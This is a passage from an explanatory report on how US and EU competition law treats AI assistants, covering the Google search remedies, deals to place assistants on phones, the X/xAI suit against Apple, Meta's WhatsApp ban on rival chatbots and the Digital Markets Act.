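Google had accepted much of this in principle, but its draft was looser for AI and would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker that did not also take Gemini. Google's lawyer argued that this should be allowed because neither Maps nor Gemini was a monopoly product, and said that Microsoft distributed its Copilot assistant similarly. Mehta saw no evidence that Microsoft did so. He added that the order was meant to let others compete with Google, not to keep Google on equal terms with them.

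OpenAI and Microsoft can therefore still seek exclusive deals that Google cannot make. That could handicap a company trying to catch up, as Google was in early 2025. This concern is weaker now that Gemini has a billion monthly users, although that figure does not show how many came through placement deals.

The parties also disputed the one-year limit. Google wanted longer contracts that its partners could leave each year without a penalty. Mehta replied that the partners had always had a choice in theory, but in practice they renewed without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, rivals know when to bid. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) singled out generative AI companies as the rivals most likely to do so.

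The enforcers had read the September opinion as making an exception for Apple that would let Google buy the ordinary Safari default on every American iPhone in a single deal, but Mehta told them in October that he had intended no such exception. Google must now keep its payments for Safari, Siri and Apple's Spotlight search independent of one another. The judgment also treats two iPhones of the same model as separate devices, so Google cannot make its payment for one depend on the other.

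Mehta rejected a general ban on "any exclusive contract" because federal rules require an injunction to specify what it forbids. If Google invents a kind of exclusive deal that the order doesn't cover, the enforcers will have to go back to court.

### A phone with Google Search and ChatGPT

Suppose a phone maker wants to keep Google's search widget, have ChatGPT open when the owner holds down the side button, and leave Gemini off the phone. Under Google's old contracts, a phone maker that wanted the Play Store also had to install the widget and Chrome, and it generally got a share of revenue only if it kept rival search engines off the phone. The contracts did allow some AI products, such as the Perplexity app on Motorola phones.

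The phone maker can now license the Play Store without taking Search, Chrome or Gemini. It can sell the widget's position to Google and the side button to OpenAI, and Google may not reduce its payment for the widget in response. It can make the opposite choice on its tablets and change both decisions a year later.

The effect on bidding could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone has four valuable positions and Google pays $4 for each, but only if it gets all four. If the phone maker sells the side button to OpenAI for $5, it loses Google's whole $16, so OpenAI would have to offer more than $16 for that one position. Under the new rules, the phone maker would lose only $4 by accepting OpenAI's $5, and would end up with $17, including $12 from Google.

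Judge Mehta did not ban payments for placement, so Google can still counter a rival's offer by bidding $6 for the button. The order lets a rival compete for one placement at a time, but a company with enough money can win all of them separately.

The order also still allows Google to deliver Search, Google Assistant and Gemini in one software package, provided the phone maker can switch off any it declines. Mehta refused to bar Google from favouring its own products, so the judgment does not require Google to give ChatGPT the same access to other apps on Android that Gemini has.

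### What an AI company can get from Google

To receive data or search results, a company must become a "qualified competitor". It has to meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest in competing with Google in search or search advertising. It must prove all this again every year. Mehta expected renewal to be easy for Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI.

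| What Google provides | For how long | Price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about its web index | Once | Google's added cost | Excludes the pages themselves |
| Data on users' searches and clicks | At least two releases | Google's added cost | Needs privacy safeguards first |
| Search results | Five years | No worse than other customers pay | 40% of a company's US queries in the first year, then less |
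| Text ads | Five years | No worse than other customers pay | Only for the user who made the query |

The index data is a list of web addresses that identifies duplicates and shows when Google first saw and last visited each page, along with a score for how likely the page is to be spam. The recipient must still fetch and process the pages. A single list will be out of date for news almost immediately, but it could save a newcomer much of the work of finding the obscure pages behind the 80-20 problem.

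The user data comes from two systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue records searches and what people did with the results. RankEmbed is an AI model that helps choose which pages to show, and Google trained it partly on 70 days of search logs. Such data might help Bing only a little, as Allcott and colleagues found, but a company starting with almost no data has more to gain.

Mehta refused the enforcers' request for the data Google uses to train Gemini models, because they offered little evidence that the data came from users' searches. An AI company may use the data it does receive to improve its own assistant, but it needs permission to share or sell that data.

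Kevin Murphy, Google's economist, warned that Google would have less reason to innovate if it had to share the results. The enforcers' economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to keep improving. Mehta took the risk seriously enough to narrow the data Google must share, but he also thought competition in AI would keep Google investing. That prediction seems safe for now, though it would be less so if the competition faded.

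The search results are probably the most useful part for an AI company in the short term, because it can use them before it has a good index of its own. Google wanted to apply its ordinary restrictions, which can include a "Powered by Google" label and a ban on reordering the results. An OpenAI witness had testified that the company was not trying to recreate Google's list of ten blue links. Mehta decided that Google's terms could be no stricter than the least restrictive ones it already gives any customer. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) notes that AI companies may use these results to serve users while they train their models on other data, but they may not train on the results themselves.

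It is unclear how the 40 percent cap applies to a chatbot, because the judgment leaves the method of counting to the court. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 prompts and needs the web for 30 of them. If every prompt counts as a query, the chatbot can send all 30 to Google. If only web searches count, it can send 12.

The judgment also excludes "synthetic queries" without defining them. An assistant may turn a person's question about a holiday into separate searches for flights, hotels and weather. A strict reading would exclude those searches because software wrote them, which would make Google's results much less useful to the companies that Mehta hoped would challenge it.

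### Why Google kept Chrome

The enforcers had wanted Google to sell Chrome, whose default search setting brings Google about a fifth of American searches. They also wanted it to sell Android if competition had not increased substantially after five years, unless Google could show that owning Android was not a significant cause.

Mehta refused both. The D.C. Circuit's Microsoft ruling set a stricter standard for break-ups than for liability, requiring a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection". Mehta thought the evidence supported a strong inference that the contracts had helped Google. But after two trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts, rather than to its own merits, to justify forcing it to sell Chrome.

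Forcing Google to sell Chrome was a doubtful remedy anyway. The enforcers had never claimed that Google broke the law by making itself the default in its own browser, and they had not shown that the other remedies would fail without a sale. Chrome also depends on Google for signing in, storing data, translating pages and warning users about dangerous sites. Mehta doubted that a buyer could replace these services without making the browser worse.

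The stricter standard is very hard to meet in a case about excluded rivals, because nobody can show how those rivals would have developed. Courts have good reason to be cautious, since they can lift a ban on contracts much more easily than they can reassemble a company. But a monopolist that excluded rivals for a decade can expect to keep its main assets. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies. The latest was in Virginia, where a judge declined to break up Google's advertising technology business.

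### Disputes over carrying out the order

The bans on tying and exclusivity needed little preparation, but data sharing could not start immediately. The enforcers must first decide how to protect users' privacy, and Google then has up to six months to build the system. The enforcers also draft the licences for data and search results. The court decides how often Google must release user data and how quickly the 40 percent cap falls.

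A technical committee of five experts advises the enforcers, at Google's expense. The Justice Department, the states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can read Google's source code, question its staff and investigate complaints from rivals.

The two sides are still arguing about how far the order goes. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint to the trial court that the enforcers are seeking unreasonable measures beyond what Mehta intended. Google may be right on some points, since Mehta had already rejected several of their proposals as too broad. But delay also helps Google, because the order's six-year term began in February 2026 whether or not any rival had received data. The court can extend the term. If the enforcers find that Google violated the judgment, they have until four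 years after it expires to ask for at least four more years of compliance.

### The appeals

Google filed its notice of appeal on January 16, 2026, according to PPC Land. It wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the whole judgment, and it separately challenges the data sharing, the supply of search results and the coverage of AI. The U.S. Department of Justice defends all three provisions. Its cross-appeal asks the court to reconsider only the payment ban and does not seek a sale of Chrome.

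The appeals court could agree that Google broke the law and still remove the AI provisions. Google could then require phone makers to take Gemini if they wanted Maps, unless someone proved in a new case that this was illegal. AI companies might also have to show that they were entering search or search advertising to get Google's data. OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple, Samsung and Mozilla have all filed briefs in the appeal.

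Both sides asked the court to hear oral argument as early as December 9, but it had not scheduled one by October 21, when the Justice Department filed the final version of its brief, so a ruling before 2027 is very unlikely. Any placement deal that Google signed when the judgment took effect must end by February 2027, so phone makers may have to choose between Gemini and its rivals again before they know whether the court will uphold the one-year limit.

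## Deals that place AI assistants on other companies' devices

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have signed agreements since 2024 to put their AI products on phone makers' devices. The companies have published few of the terms, so most of what follows comes from press reports and testimony at the 2025 remedies hearing.

| Deal | Who pays | Exclusive? | Brand the user sees | Who gets the user's data |
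|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Apple's Siri, from December 2024 | No reported fee; Apple takes a cut of subscriptions | No, according to both companies | ChatGPT, inside Siri | OpenAI, with limits |
| Gemini on Samsung phones, from January 2025 | Google pays Samsung | No, according to Google | Gemini | Google |
| Perplexity and Copilot on Motorola phones, from 2025 | Not disclosed | No, since both are on the same phones | Perplexity and Copilot | Perplexity and Microsoft |
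| Gemini models underneath Siri, announced January 2026 | Apple pays Google, reportedly about $1 billion a year | No, according to a person familiar with the deal | Siri | Apple; apparently not Google |

### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2024, when Apple was behind in generative AI. ChatGPT would answer harder questions for Siri and help with Apple's tools for writing text and making pictures. Bloomberg reported at the time that Apple was paying OpenAI no cash. OpenAI hoped to earn money from subscriptions, which iPhone owners can buy in the Settings app. Apple takes a cut of those sales, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026).

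Apple had compared the opportunity to its search deal with Google, and OpenAI expected billions of dollars a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*. ChatGPT's main paid plan cost $20 a month when the companies signed, so about 8.3 million subscribers, fewer than one for every hundred Apple devices in use, would have brought in $2 billion a year before Apple's cut. The actual income fell far short of OpenAI's expectations.

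OpenAI blames Apple's design. Siri users had to say or type the word "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it, and the answer appeared in a small window with less information than the ChatGPT app gives. By May 2026, OpenAI was considering sending Apple a notice of breach of contract. The New York Times' *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026) points out that the threat could be a negotiating tactic.

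OpenAI found in its own studies that Apple's customers overwhelmingly preferred the separate ChatGPT app. Apple's design may have put them off, or they may have had no use for a reduced version of an app they already liked. The episode is therefore poor evidence of the value of a real default to an assistant. Siri still answered first, and Apple decided how easy ChatGPT was to find.

The deal also gave OpenAI less data to learn from than Google gets from a Safari search. Apple said in 2024 that it would hide users' IP addresses and that OpenAI would not store requests from people who had not connected a ChatGPT account. ChatGPT's usual data policies applied to people who had connected one.

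### Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot on Android phones

Google's agreement with Samsung is much more like a search contract. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall Gemini. Samsung received a fixed monthly fee for each device and a share of any advertising revenue from the Gemini app, under a contract of at least two years. Holding down the side button on that year's Galaxy S25 opened Gemini instead of Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, which it had opened on earlier models.

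Fitzgerald said that Samsung could still install other assistants, and that Microsoft and Perplexity had also held talks with Samsung. Documents from the hearing show that Google considered exclusive terms for Gemini before settling on looser ones.

The Gemini app carried no ads at the time, so Google was paying for a position that earned it little. The Justice Department sees such payments as a monopolist using money from its search defaults to buy the default position for AI assistants. But Gemini was far behind ChatGPT in early 2025, and companies in that position often pay for promotion. The payments alone can't show which explanation is right. Mehta's order now limits such contracts to one year for phones sold in the United States.

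Motorola put Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot alongside Gemini on phones it released in the spring of 2025, but Perplexity's app had no prominent place on them. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, testified that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant but could not get out of its obligations to Google. Shortly before the hearing, Google had written to its partners that they were free to install rival AI products. Both accounts can be true, because permission to install an app does not include permission to make it the default assistant.

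Perplexity later got a better position from Samsung. In February 2026, Samsung announced that users of new Galaxy phones could call up Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex", and that the phones would also offer Gemini. Mehta's judgment took effect the same month. But if Fitzgerald described the Gemini contract correctly, Samsung could have done this earlier, so the timing does not show that the judgment led to the deal.

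### The Gemini models underneath Siri

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple would base its next foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features, on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. The statement did not include a price. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

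Apple had few alternatives to Google. Kshirsagar counts only OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Bloomberg report that Google won partly on price. The Next Web reports that Apple considered OpenAI, but that OpenAI declined because it was dissatisfied with its first deal with Apple.

Users of the new Siri see Apple's brand. ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026), a report on the Japanese release in October, describes Siri's underlying models as Apple's own, developed in cooperation with Google.

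When the companies announced the deal, Axios' *Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter* reported that it was unclear what access Google would have to customer data. According to the joint statement, Apple's AI features will continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests privately on servers. AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* took this to mean that Google would receive no user data.

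In June, however, The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported that the new Siri's model ran in Google Cloud. Apple's announcement that month again mentioned only its devices and Private Cloud Compute. Both accounts can be true if Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to machines in Google's data centres. Google could then host those machines without being able to read what people ask Siri.

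### How supplying a model differs from holding a default

When an iPhone owner searches for running shoes in Safari, she sees Google's name and Google learns from her clicks. If she asks Siri instead, Apple's software receives the question and a model based on Gemini helps write the answer. Apple presents the answer as Siri's, so she may never find out that Google was involved. Under the reported terms, Apple pays Google a fee, and Google learns nothing from her clicks.

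Apple could replace Google's model without asking the user to do anything. But if Apple replaced Google as the search engine in Safari, the user would see an unfamiliar results page and could switch back. Google's position as a model supplier therefore depends on the length of its contract and the work Apple would have to do to adapt its software to another model, and users' inertia does little to protect it.

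The Next Web counts more than 1.5 billion active Apple devices. Spread over that number, Google's $20 billion for search comes to about $13 per device each year, and Apple's $1 billion for Gemini comes to about 67 cents. The model's cost per user is higher, since many older devices can't run the new Siri. The difference in size between the two payments is weak evidence of either company's market power, because the search payment is a share of what Google earns from advertisers, while the Gemini payment is the price of a component.

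People who see the same foreclosure in Apple's search and AI deals with Google put more weight on Apple's choice to work with Google instead of building a competing product. Apple had the customers and devices to challenge Google in both markets. Rivals may also be unable to compete for much of Apple's business until a multiyear contract expires.

That argument has some force in the market for models. Apple may also buy from Anthropic, but it is unlikely to build Siri around two suppliers at once, so competing suppliers could wait years for a chance at the largest order. The argument is weaker for assistants. A supplier that lost the contract lost a fee, but its customers did not move to the Gemini app as a result, because the deal helped Siri instead.

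Apple's incentives also differ between the two deals. Building its own search engine would have cost Apple its share of Google's revenue, whereas building its own model would save it the fee for Gemini. Even so, the Gemini deal may weaken Apple's efforts to build its own model, because Apple has less need for one if it can buy a good model cheaply. Apple says it still wants to build advanced models, and Kshirsagar suggests watching whether that work speeds up or shrinks.

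### Whether the US order covers the Siri deal

Axios noted that the multiyear Siri agreement appeared to conflict with the one-year limit in Mehta's order. A person familiar with the agreement replied that it was not exclusive and did not involve search or the distribution of the Gemini app.

The deal probably falls outside the order as worded. The order limits the placement of Google's products, but Apple is placing its own product, Siri, and is paying Google. An enforcer could argue that a model built to answer general questions is itself an AI product under the order, but this would stretch rules written mainly about apps, buttons and default settings.

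Max Kalsner Kershen, a law student at Vanderbilt, considered the question in *Would Exclusive Agreements to Integrate Google's Gemini into iPhones Conflict*, written before the companies announced the deal. Kershen thought it plausible that the agreement would comply, since Mehta had been lenient about payments, but cautioned that this depended on terms nobody outside the companies had seen.

Some of those terms could still matter. If Google paid Apple more for search in return for keeping Claude out of Siri, the deal would break the ban on paying a distributor to leave out rivals. There are no reports of such an arrangement. The order also still covers Google's payments for web searches that begin in Siri, whichever model generates Siri's answers.

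### Whether Apple has opened Siri to other assistants

Shortly before Apple's developer conference in June 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) described a planned feature, Extensions, that would let iPhone owners use any participating AI service instead of ChatGPT in Siri and Apple's writing and picture tools. More than a year earlier, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had testified that he hoped to reach an agreement with Apple for Gemini.

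Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that Apple did not mention the feature at the conference. The Next Web reported that Apple had built a settings page and an App Store section for it but switched both off. Its article suggests several reasons. Apple was telling European regulators that giving outside assistants deep access to iPhones was dangerous, OpenAI was threatening legal action, and Apple wanted attention for its own rebuilt assistant. Apple has given no explanation, so these reasons are the outlet's inferences.

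The new Siri app starts with Siri but offers a quick way to switch to ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026). This removes some of the effort OpenAI complained about and leaves Siri as the default.

In September, a developer who examines Apple's code found that the preparations went further. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes a mechanism that would let Claude appear inside Siri as ChatGPT does. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri-Unterbau*, reports that other code would let an app replace the model that Siri uses on Apple's servers, but that neither feature was available to the public.

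Apple opened part of Siri to all developers in November. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that any developer can now test actions that Siri carries out inside the developer's app, and can submit them to the App Store from the spring. A food delivery company could, for instance, let Siri place an order. This helps the company and makes Siri more useful, but it does not let iPhone owners choose Claude to take the request instead.

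Apple has opened Siri to other companies' apps, but ChatGPT remains the only outside assistant built into it. The unused code suggests that the obstacle to adding others is Apple's decision rather than a technical problem. The code doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are about money, safety or Apple's wish to promote Siri.

### The suit by X and xAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's social network X and his AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas. They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. X and xAI now belong to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and xAI is called SpaceXAI.

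The complaint relied on two arguments familiar from the older cases. It alleged that only ChatGPT would learn from the enormous number of requests iPhone owners make through Siri, much as Google learns from searches. It also alleged that Apple wanted to hold back AI-powered "super apps", which combine many services and could make people care less about which phone they own. Microsoft had similarly feared that Netscape's browser would make people care less about which operating system they used.

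Musk's companies called the integration exclusive and claimed that Apple reinforced the exclusivity by featuring ChatGPT on the App Store's list of "Must-Have Apps" while sidelining rivals. Apple answered that no agreement kept it from working with other chatbots, and that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*). It also said that people could use any chatbot through an app or a browser, and that X and Grok ranked high in the App Store.

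In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed. He wrote in a brief order that this was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider the disputed facts later.

The known facts about the contract favour Apple. Admitting a rival would have cost Apple money under its search deal with Google, but nobody has reported that the ChatGPT deal worked this way. In 2026 Apple signed with Google and prepared to admit Claude. OpenAI, despite its quarrel with Apple, agrees that the partnership was never meant to be exclusive. Musk's companies can reply that, whatever the contract allowed, ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot in Siri for two years. But an antitrust plaintiff has to show that an agreement caused this, and Apple may instead have been slow to add others or have wanted to protect Siri.

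OpenAI's grievances also make the alleged harm harder to prove. If few people used ChatGPT through Siri, the deal cannot have given OpenAI much data or taken many users from Grok. This would not weaken the claim about the App Store's lists, which does not depend on Siri.

On September 14, 2026, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple, and Pittman agreed the same day. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the companies cannot file those claims again (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The two sides did not disclose their terms. A voluntary dismissal is not a finding, so the court has never decided whether Apple did anything wrong (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

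The next day OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. A promise to put Grok in Siri, for example, would have made it harder to argue that ChatGPT had an exclusive place there. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports that Pittman first ordered the companies to give him a copy to read privately.

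The court then refused OpenAI's request, finding that the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. OpenAI must now defend the Siri partnership without Apple as a co-defendant. Musk's companies, which had sued for billions of dollars, still have to prove that the partnership shut out Grok.

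## When a platform owner favours its own assistant

A company that owns an operating system, a search engine or a messaging app can build its own assistant into that product without a contract, as Apple did with Siri on the iPhone. The assistant then reaches people who already use the product. Other companies need the owner's agreement, as OpenAI did to get ChatGPT into Siri. The owner can also reserve functions for its own assistant, such as the wake word or permission to act inside other apps. If rivals already reach people through its platform, it can change the terms to shut them out.

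Judge Mehta's order mainly restricts Google's contracts, so it does little to stop a platform owner from favouring its own assistant. Most of the enforcement against this so far has come from Europe.

### AI answers inside Google Search

Someone who asks Google how long boiled eggs keep may get an AI Overview above the links, whether or not she wanted one. Google told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users. AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with the search engine, usually takes an extra click. It had about 100 million monthly users at the time, when Google offered it only in the United States and India.

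The 2 billion figure for AI Overviews counts people who saw a summary, while nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT chose to open it. The figure is therefore little evidence of which product people prefer. It does show how quickly Google can put AI in front of people who came for something else, and anyone satisfied with the summary has less reason to ask ChatGPT the same question.

Google's search deals put its AI summaries, called AI Overviews, on other companies' devices. When Apple makes Google the default in Safari, iPhone owners get Google's results page with the AI Overviews on it, so Google needs no separate agreement about AI.

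An American court would probably be reluctant to treat Google's summary and links as two products tied together. Google can also point to a specific benefit, since a summary is often quicker to read than several web pages. Microsoft could not do the same for the design changes that the court condemned in its case.

In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking the DMA's rule against ranking its own services above rivals' (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rule is easiest to apply where Google lists its own hotel or shopping service among competing ones. It would be harder to apply to AI Overviews, because Google could argue that a summary of the results is part of the search engine and not a separate service.

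### Copilot and the limits of preinstallation

Few products have had better placement than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft put it on the Windows taskbar, in Edge and in Office programs, and PC makers began adding a Copilot key to keyboards in 2024. Windows runs on more than a billion computers. Yet in October 2025 Microsoft told investors that its Copilots had about 150 million monthly users in total, including users of the versions for programmers and office workers. ChatGPT, whose maker doesn't own an operating system, reached a billion in August 2026.

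The Office version has also sold slowly. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3 percent of the more than 450 million seats that businesses pay for in Microsoft 365, its Office subscription. These sales are a poor test of placement, though, because the add-on had a list price of $30 a month per user, which many employers may have thought too expensive.

The free Copilot in Windows is a better test, and it supports Google's argument that preinstallation cannot make people use a product. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so a better model is unlikely to explain most of ChatGPT's lead over it. People may have preferred ChatGPT's design or got used to it first. Many also wanted an assistant on their phones, where Microsoft has no operating system.

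Placement can still matter, despite Copilot's weakness. A browser's default search engine receives queries that people were going to type into the address bar anyway. Bing, the default in Microsoft's Edge, gets most searches there. AI Overviews benefit from the same habit, but people have to do something new to use a Copilot button.

Gemini on Android falls somewhere in between. Google is replacing Google Assistant with it, so it takes over a wake word and buttons that some people already use. Its audience also grew quickly in late 2025, after Google released a popular image editor. Preinstallation may have made Gemini easy to try, but it cannot account for that growth, because the number of Android phones had hardly changed.

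### How Meta closed WhatsApp

Businesses such as travel agents connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used the same interface to offer their assistants as contacts that people could message. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). Meta did not depend on the interface because it had built Meta AI into the app.

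On October 15, 2025, Meta banned companies from WhatsApp's business interface if their main product there was a general-purpose assistant. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from January 15, 2026, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity left.

Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, acted first. It widened the case in November and then imposed interim measures, according to escadas's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Brazil's authority suspended the ban there in January, and PPC Land reported daily fines of 250,000 reais. Meta exempted users in both countries. The European Commission opened its own investigation on December 4 and told Meta on February 9 that it intended to order access restored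 while the case continued.

On March 4, Meta changed its policy to let rival assistants return if they paid a fee. A developer of the small assistant Poke said the fee made it "just as impossible to operate on WhatsApp as the outright ban did" (quoted in eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*).

Such a fee affects assistants more than most other services because people exchange so many messages with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta charged 5 cents per reply. A shop that sends a customer three messages a month would pay 15 cents, while an assistant that sends someone 20 replies a day would pay about €30 a month, more than most users would pay for a subscription.

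In April the Commission concluded provisionally that the fee had the same effect as the ban. Hancock reports that Meta offered a month of free access in May. The Commission did not accept that as a solution, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore the pre-October 15 terms within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

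ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on July 13, but only in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*.

### Why the Commission rarely acts this early

An order of this kind is called an interim measure. EU law allows one if the Commission can show that the company appears, at first sight, to have broken competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The measure must also be proportionate. The Commission does not have to prove the whole case first, which matters because its competition investigations take almost four years on average. The Google Shopping case took 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment.

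Even so, the Commission had used the power only once since the current rules took effect in 2004. In 2019, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in contracts with six customers. Broadcom settled about a year later.

*A rare show of force* (2026), by the law firm Houthoff, describes interim measures as powerful but historically underused. Lawyers and officials have complained that irreparable harm is too hard to prove. The Commission also had a setback after it ordered IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license its system to competitors in 2001. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court suspended the order within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order.

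In Meta's case, the first part of the test depends on what WhatsApp had allowed before. The Commission found that Meta had probably dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. A dominant company can usually refuse to open its product to rivals unless they cannot compete without it. But Meta had let rivals onto WhatsApp and then removed them, and Steptoe explains that this makes it easier for an enforcer to establish an abuse. This rule protects companies that built a business on access they had been given. It could also make owners more cautious about opening a platform, because closing it again may be illegal.

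Meta disputes that WhatsApp is a key channel for assistants, and in OpenAI's case it has a good argument. Fifty million people is about a twentieth of the billion who used ChatGPT each month by August 2026, and ChatGPT reached that total after half a year off WhatsApp in most countries. A small company without a famous app could depend on WhatsApp much more. The Commission only has to show a risk to competition in the market as a whole, so OpenAI's success does not settle the question. But the final decision will need better evidence of what smaller assistants lost.

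Meta also argued that the assistants put technical strain on its systems and that its fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected these arguments in its full decision, published on October 20, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera had said in June that Meta gave "no convincing justification" for its changes. She also stressed that the order required no new engineering, since Meta only had to resume what it had done voluntarily.

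Meta has a stronger complaint about money. It told the Associated Press that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (quoted in Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). If assistants send far more messages than ordinary businesses, Meta may have to bear the cost for three years. The Commission objected that this particular fee was too high for rivals to survive. A final decision could therefore allow a smaller fee based on Meta's costs, which would answer Meta's complaint without shutting rivals out of WhatsApp again.

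Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. There are no reports that the court has ruled, or that it has suspended the order as it did in the IMS Health case. Its judgment will matter beyond WhatsApp, because Ribera has promised to use interim measures again in similar circumstances. The court will have to decide how much evidence the Commission needs to show that a young market is about to tip.

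### Why the Digital Markets Act has not reached assistants directly

The Commission did not use the DMA, even though WhatsApp is already subject to it. Steptoe explains that none of the DMA's duties fitted the case. The DMA requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services, but an AI assistant that people reach through a business account is not one.

The law includes virtual assistants among the services it can regulate. It defines one as software that responds to requests and "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". Siri fits this definition easily. A chatbot that only writes text might not, but one that books taxis or operates the lights probably would.

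Yet the Commission had designated no virtual assistant by mid-September 2026, as Constantin reported. The usual thresholds are one obstacle. A service normally needs 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year, which for an assistant means developers who make their services available through it. An assistant can have an enormous audience but fewer than 10,000 such developers. The Commission can designate a service that misses these thresholds, as it did with the iPad's operating system, but it has to investigate the market first. In March, European broadcasters asked it to use this process for assistants including Siri.

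In its first review of the DMA, in April, the Commission decided against adding generative AI to the list of services. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission will instead apply the law to AI built into services it has already designated, or to AI products that fit an existing category. This covers Gemini where it is part of Android, and AI Overviews in Google Search. A white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics notes that a company offering only an assistant can escape the law however large it becomes, unless its product fits a category such as search engines or virtual assistants.

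The DMA requires a choice screen for assistants, as it does for browsers and search engines, but only when someone first uses an assistant that the Commission has designated. Because there is no such designation, a new Android phone in Europe shows a choice screen for search engines but does not have to show one for assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

ChatGPT did come under stricter rules on August 31, but through a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, as *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains. OpenAI must assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and pay for independent audits. These duties concern harm to users and society, and do not require OpenAI to open ChatGPT to competitors.

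### What Android reserves for Gemini

The DMA has covered Google's Android since 2023, which gave the Commission another way to deal with assistants. The law requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission began working out what this meant for AI, and it issued its decision on July 16.

Someone who is cooking might call out to her phone, "Order my usual from the Thai place." The phone has to detect the wake word while its screen is off. The assistant then has to find out which dish she usually orders, open the delivery app, choose the dish and enter her address, without taking over the screen. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the functions needed for such tasks are available almost exclusively to Gemini.

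The decision covers 11 features. Google may require an assistant to pass a certification process before it can use the ones that could do the most damage if misused.

| Stage | What rival assistants will be able to use | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | A long press on the home button; a wake word that works at any time | No |
| Understanding the situation | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
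| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Carrying out the task | Commands to other apps; automatic control of an app's screen; phone settings | Yes |
| Running on the phone | Google's on-device AI models; the rival's own models; work in the background | No |

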